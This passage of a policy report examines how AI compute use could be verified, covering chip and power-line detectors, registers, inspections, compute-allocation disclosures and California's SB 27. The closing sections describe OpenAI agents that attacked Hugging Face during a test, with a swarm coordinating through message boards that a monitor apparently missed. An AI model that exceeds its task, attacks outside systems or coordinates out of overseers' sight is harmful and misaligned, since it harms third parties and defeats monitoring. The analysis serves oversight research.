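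### Sensors closer to the chips

Readings from individual chips contain more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to separate training from inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 43–87% of the hardest disguised training, which was of a kind absent from its own training data.

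The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.06%, so 1,000 checks of honest work would produce about 31 false alarms. In the experiment, 97% of its training alarms were correct, partly because 62% of the recorded runs were training. A far smaller share of alarms would be correct if nearly all the work were honest inference.

A more basic problem is that the sensor sits inside the operator's hardware, so the operator could report false readings unless the chips protected and signed them. Chips that do this securely enough are not yet available. The method is more useful to a cloud provider checking its customers, because the customers don't control the machines.

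In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which does not happen in inference. The disadvantage is that the verifier needs physical access to the chips, and probably a continuous presence on site.

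Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained his detector to recognise the operator's permitted work and flag anything else, rather than to recognise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

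The detector also needs a complete and accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake. But a corrupted recording could cause the detector to miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so the verifier would have to supervise the recording closely.

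| Question | Source | Data | Who controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a large training run under way at this site? | Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | The verifier |
| How much undeclared computing could there be? | Kimpson and colleagues | Measured on A100s, using the chips' own energy counters | The verifier in the proposed use, though not in the experiment |
| Is this chip training a model? | Rahman and Tajdari | Measured on nine models of chip | The operator, or the cloud provider if a customer is renting |
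| Is this chip training a model? | Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured on one H200 | The verifier |
| Is this chip doing only its declared work? | Kimpson | Measured on one H200 | The verifier |

### What a perfect detector would miss

Even a detector that made no mistakes would not show what a model is for or how capable it is. A model for designing medicines and one for designing pathogens could draw power in the same pattern during training and use the same amount of energy.

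A detector would not show what the model's agents do either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, which is inference. If OpenAI had declared that it was running inference, a detector would have confirmed that declaration during the attack.

Reinforcement learning could be hard to classify because it mixes inference with training. Its power use might have a weaker or less regular rhythm, and the simulation of data centre power did not include it separately.

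### Other ways to check

Power readings from a known site don't help if a company or government has another site that outsiders don't know about. Most proposals therefore combine several checks. Ansari rated how ready these checks are, using "near-term" for those that need engineering work but no basic research.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has each chip, from the factory onwards | Near-term |
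| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; a version that strongly resists tampering needs research |
| Cloud customer check | Who is renting large amounts of computing, and for what stated purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site uses as much power as a large cluster | Usable now; near-term for recognising AI training |
| On-site inspection | What equipment is there | Usable now |
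| Metering on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research |

Location checks time how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. On-chip metering is much further off. Development could take 18 months to four years, and another four years could pass before enough of the new chips are in use.

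Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspectors, and seven include registers of chip locations. Five include power monitoring, and only two include checks on cloud customers. Inspectors can observe things that meters can't measure, but they need to know which sites to visit. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres it had identified held only 15% of them.

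Electricity companies may be able to narrow the search. Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes do. Utilities already look for loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from power lines with those from customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

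Parshall estimates that around 235,000 American business sites use enough electricity for a cluster of 16 chips to go unnoticed, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over such clusters would need about 131 of them to finish within two years. The chance that 5,300 random inspections would miss them all is:

(1 − 131 / 235,000)^5,300 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore need about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden cluster. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they visit the right building. If they recognised only half, they would need roughly twice as many visits.

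## Verified reports on how AI companies divide their compute

A power meter may show that a site is training a model, but not whether the work is meant to make AI more capable or safer. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies would regularly publish how they divide all their compute and let outside auditors check the figures.

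The group wants the reports mainly as a first step towards "pacing", or delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. By late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Senator Scott Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois called for a safety pact that would go further, committing companies to pace development, with independent verification, until safety research catches up.

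### Why count all compute

A compute total for each training run leaves out much of the work that makes AI better. A company could run 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Together they would use 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold for a training run, but each would use only a thousandth of the lower European threshold. Post-training and AI agents that do research also use compute in many small pieces.

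*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that delaying only the large training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when it was allowed to train again. The methods could also be stolen before then.

Lifland also argues that a company can evade almost any restriction, even one that doesn't mention compute, such as a requirement to monitor every agent, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Auditors therefore have to establish both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. Company logs can help only with the first task, so auditors need chip registers, meters and inspections for the second.

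The idea has some support outside the group. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* favours limits on research compute over six-month training pauses, data centre moratoriums or taxes on tokens, all of which it expects to have significant downsides.

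### From a log entry to a published share

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a reporting system in which a company would first log every workload in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for an hour. Each entry would give the chip type, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, links to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
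| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | User's account, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the data feeds into training, links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, link to the workload it is monitoring |

The links matter because an employee may start an agent that then launches dozens of experiments. The transcripts will have gaps because some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data.

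The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on an H100. Suppose it has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are four times as fast, and uses 20,000 of the new ones for research. Research takes up 10% of the chip-hours but 16% of the computing power:

20,000 × 4 / (100,000 + 100,000 × 4) = 0.16

A company that counted only hours would appear to meet a 15% cap while breaking it.

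AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads. Anything that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. Idle chips, such as spares and newly installed racks, would form a separate category.

Finally, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from the research it had classed as not improving capabilities. Each draw would select a project with probability in proportion to its compute, so one that used 10% of that class's compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing (1 − 0.9³⁰), and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance.

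A third-party auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to documents that carry more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives to check the figures more carefully themselves if they could be punished for false ones.

### The example

Dean and Larsen illustrate a report with made-up shares for a company before and after pacing.

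| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the share of compute that counts as capabilities work, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the difference goes to customers, so the company could earn more in the short term while slowing its research.

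A company the size of OpenAI would still have a lot of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 20% of which is 340,000. At 40% utilisation, those 340,000 could perform about 1.06 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the public estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The company could therefore train another model of that size, but it would have almost nothing left for experiments during that time.

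A cap on the share also does not limit the amount of compute. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In their summary of this claim, they don't say what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a lot under the 15% cap they use to estimate the effects of pacing.

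| What the 6% is a percentage of | Possible true share when a company reports 15% | Amount over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The company's total compute | 21% | 40% |
| The capabilities compute it reports | 15.9% | 6% |

The first reading seems more natural because the reports give every other figure as a share of total compute. For a company of OpenAI's size, 6% of the total would be 102,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days these could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a training run three times the American threshold. To be sure the true share stayed below 15%, a regulator would have to set the limit on reported compute at 9%.

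Even a true share of 21% would be less than a third of the original 66%. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had slowed down substantially, but a regulator could not use it to punish a company for reporting 16%.

The 6% is also an estimate for a system nobody has built, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute allocation.

### The estimate of a year's delay

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems do AI research and so improve AI faster and faster. They are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They also think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would need to use that time to agree on something more durable.

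A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities work from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction. If a company's total compute grew fivefold a year, as the compute for the largest training runs does, its capabilities researchers would always have the amount of compute they would otherwise have had 11 months earlier (5^0.92 ≈ 4.4). If the total grew only threefold a year, the lag would be 16 months. But this calculation ignores AI's own contribution to research, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

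The estimate assumes that compute is a major constraint on research. If researchers or their agents could learn nearly as much from fewer experiments, the delay would be shorter. Another weakness, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August, is that a constant cap would provide most of its extra time while AI was still relatively weak. They most want extra time later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research.

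### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California state senator Josh Becker introduced a version of the idea as a bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), on 7 December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Becker's office presents the bill as a way to make AI safety keep pace with innovation (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*).

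Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* summarises a press release from the senator's office. Under the bill, large developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, could limit compute, restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risks, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options.

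The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Besides the cap, these companies would have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate their own research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

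| | Dean and Larsen's proposal | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | About every two weeks | Monthly |
| Unit | GPU-hours on a common scale | Operations, by a method each developer chooses |
| Cap on research | 15% in the estimate of a year's delay | Not yet set |
| Start of the cap | January 2027 in the same estimate | 1 April 2027 |
| Independent verification | For each report | Required from 1 October 2028 |

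The last row shows the bill's biggest weakness as a transparency measure. For 18 months, companies would face a cap, but no outsider would have to check their figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in that period. They support the bill, and the AI Futures Project has advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms are probably not meant to weaken it.

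Their main concern is the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, which better methods keep making more capable. It could also let a startup do the research and then benefit from the results. They also fear the cap will come too late. One of the group's forecasters gives even odds that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start.

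Breaking the rules could cost a company $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. Only the attorney general could enforce it. In November, Bonta's office sued OpenAI over its failure to secure and monitor the tests behind the summer's incidents, Focal News reported.

The new legislature has not yet considered the bill. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

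Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year ago, because he would have thought a badly run system more dangerous than waiting. He reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports the bill, while another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, is worried about caps based on a fraction of compute. One problem is that such caps favour larger companies. At 15%, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 could use 30,000 and could not catch up by putting more of its chips into research. Companies would also have a reason to buy more chips for customers, since each purchase would raise their research limit.

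### Relabelling research as safety work

A company with a cap on its capabilities compute would gain a lot from classifying capabilities work as safety work. If the cap were 15% of its compute and it reclassified work that used another three percentage points, it would have a fifth more compute for capabilities than the cap allows.

Many projects could honestly go in either class. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities. That rule makes cheating harder but could discourage some of the most practical safety research, which would have to compete for space under the cap. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the lack of one matters little as long as work outside the cap can't improve capabilities much.

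Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified research and about research on outside compute that never enters the company's log. Both can happen without a deliberate lie. If managers chose the more convenient class in every doubtful case, the total could be badly wrong even though each decision was defensible. Dean and Larsen want each company to state explicitly in every report that it is doing neither.

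In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested avoiding most of these judgements by making companies publish the results and most of the code of anything they counted as safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute for published safety work and raising it to perhaps 25% if the results were good.

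### Secrets, cost and access

The published shares would reveal some of a company's strategy but little about its methods. The audit poses a greater risk to trade secrets because the log includes code, datasets and transcripts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an auditing environment that releases only a report in an agreed format. Its equipment would rerun some of the work to check the records. This design is for parties that don't trust each other at all, such as rival countries. Confidentiality agreements might be enough for an American auditor, though a company worried about leaks could still resist giving the auditor full access.

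Nobody has settled how much verification would cost or who would pay. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 was still being determined. Five companies reporting monthly would produce 60 reports a year, and reporting every two weeks would produce 130. Auditors could not spend eleven weeks on each report, as METR did on its investigation at Anthropic, so they would need to check the logging system thoroughly once and then test samples of its logs.

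Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw. In comments on the August proposal that the AI Futures Project published, one reader pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, and another that bank examiners have a legal right to enter. A third estimated that new federal rules on pacing would take four to six years. That would be far too slow given the group's forecasts, which helps explain why a state bill with an April start date appeals to the group despite the bill's flaws.

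### China and other objections

Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States could slow down and then speed up again if necessary, in reply to opponents of pacing, who fear that China would overtake it. They estimate that the US lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped altogether, because Chinese companies depend partly on American models and methods. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

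This reply is reasonable for a short slowdown, but it leaves little room for error. The proposed cap would delay American progress by about a year, which could erase most or all of the American lead if China continued at full speed. A government would also need to notice in time that China was catching up, and the reports would cover only American companies.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and moving resources elsewhere only if companies exceed them, because slowing this research could also delay new medicines and economic growth. The AI Futures Project's cap would apply whether or not anyone had measured such a risk. IFP's approach would also need reliable information about what companies use their compute for, so the two groups disagree mostly about the cap, not the reports.

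Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's broader plan for a deal between the US and China. It argues that pausing software progress while countries keep building data centres would leave a huge stock of compute that could speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. A domestic cap has a milder version of this problem, because a company could quickly move the chips serving customers back to research once the cap ended.

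*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as the split between training and inference are not enough to rule out secret development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual workloads. Dean and Larsen's log would contain such evidence, but the published reports would consist mainly of totals, so the public would be relying on the auditor.

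### Whether the logs would have shown the swarm

Logs of this kind would have included the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the published shares would not have revealed them. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents in the swarm processed 10 million tokens with a model that used a trillion parameters for each token:

1,200 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two weeks at 40% utilisation. The swarm would have used 0.003% of that. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would round to zero when the company reported its shares in whole percentages.

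The log would have listed the agents' activity as internal use of a model, the category that includes evaluations. An auditor could have found the name of the research model, the account that started the test, the times and the transcripts, but the entries would have looked like many separate attempts at the same test. The log links each agent to the jobs it launched, but these agents gave one another assignments through a message board, so an auditor would have had to read and compare the transcripts to see that they were working together.

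The entries for monitoring might have been more useful. Each would link a monitor to the workload it was watching, so an auditor could list every agent run without a monitor. OpenAI has reported no alert from 8 July, when agents set up their second message board. The log could have shown whether a monitor missed the activity or none was running.

Once OpenAI knew the dates of the attack and Hugging Face's name, a searchable log that the agents could not alter could also have helped it find out sooner that the agents were its own.
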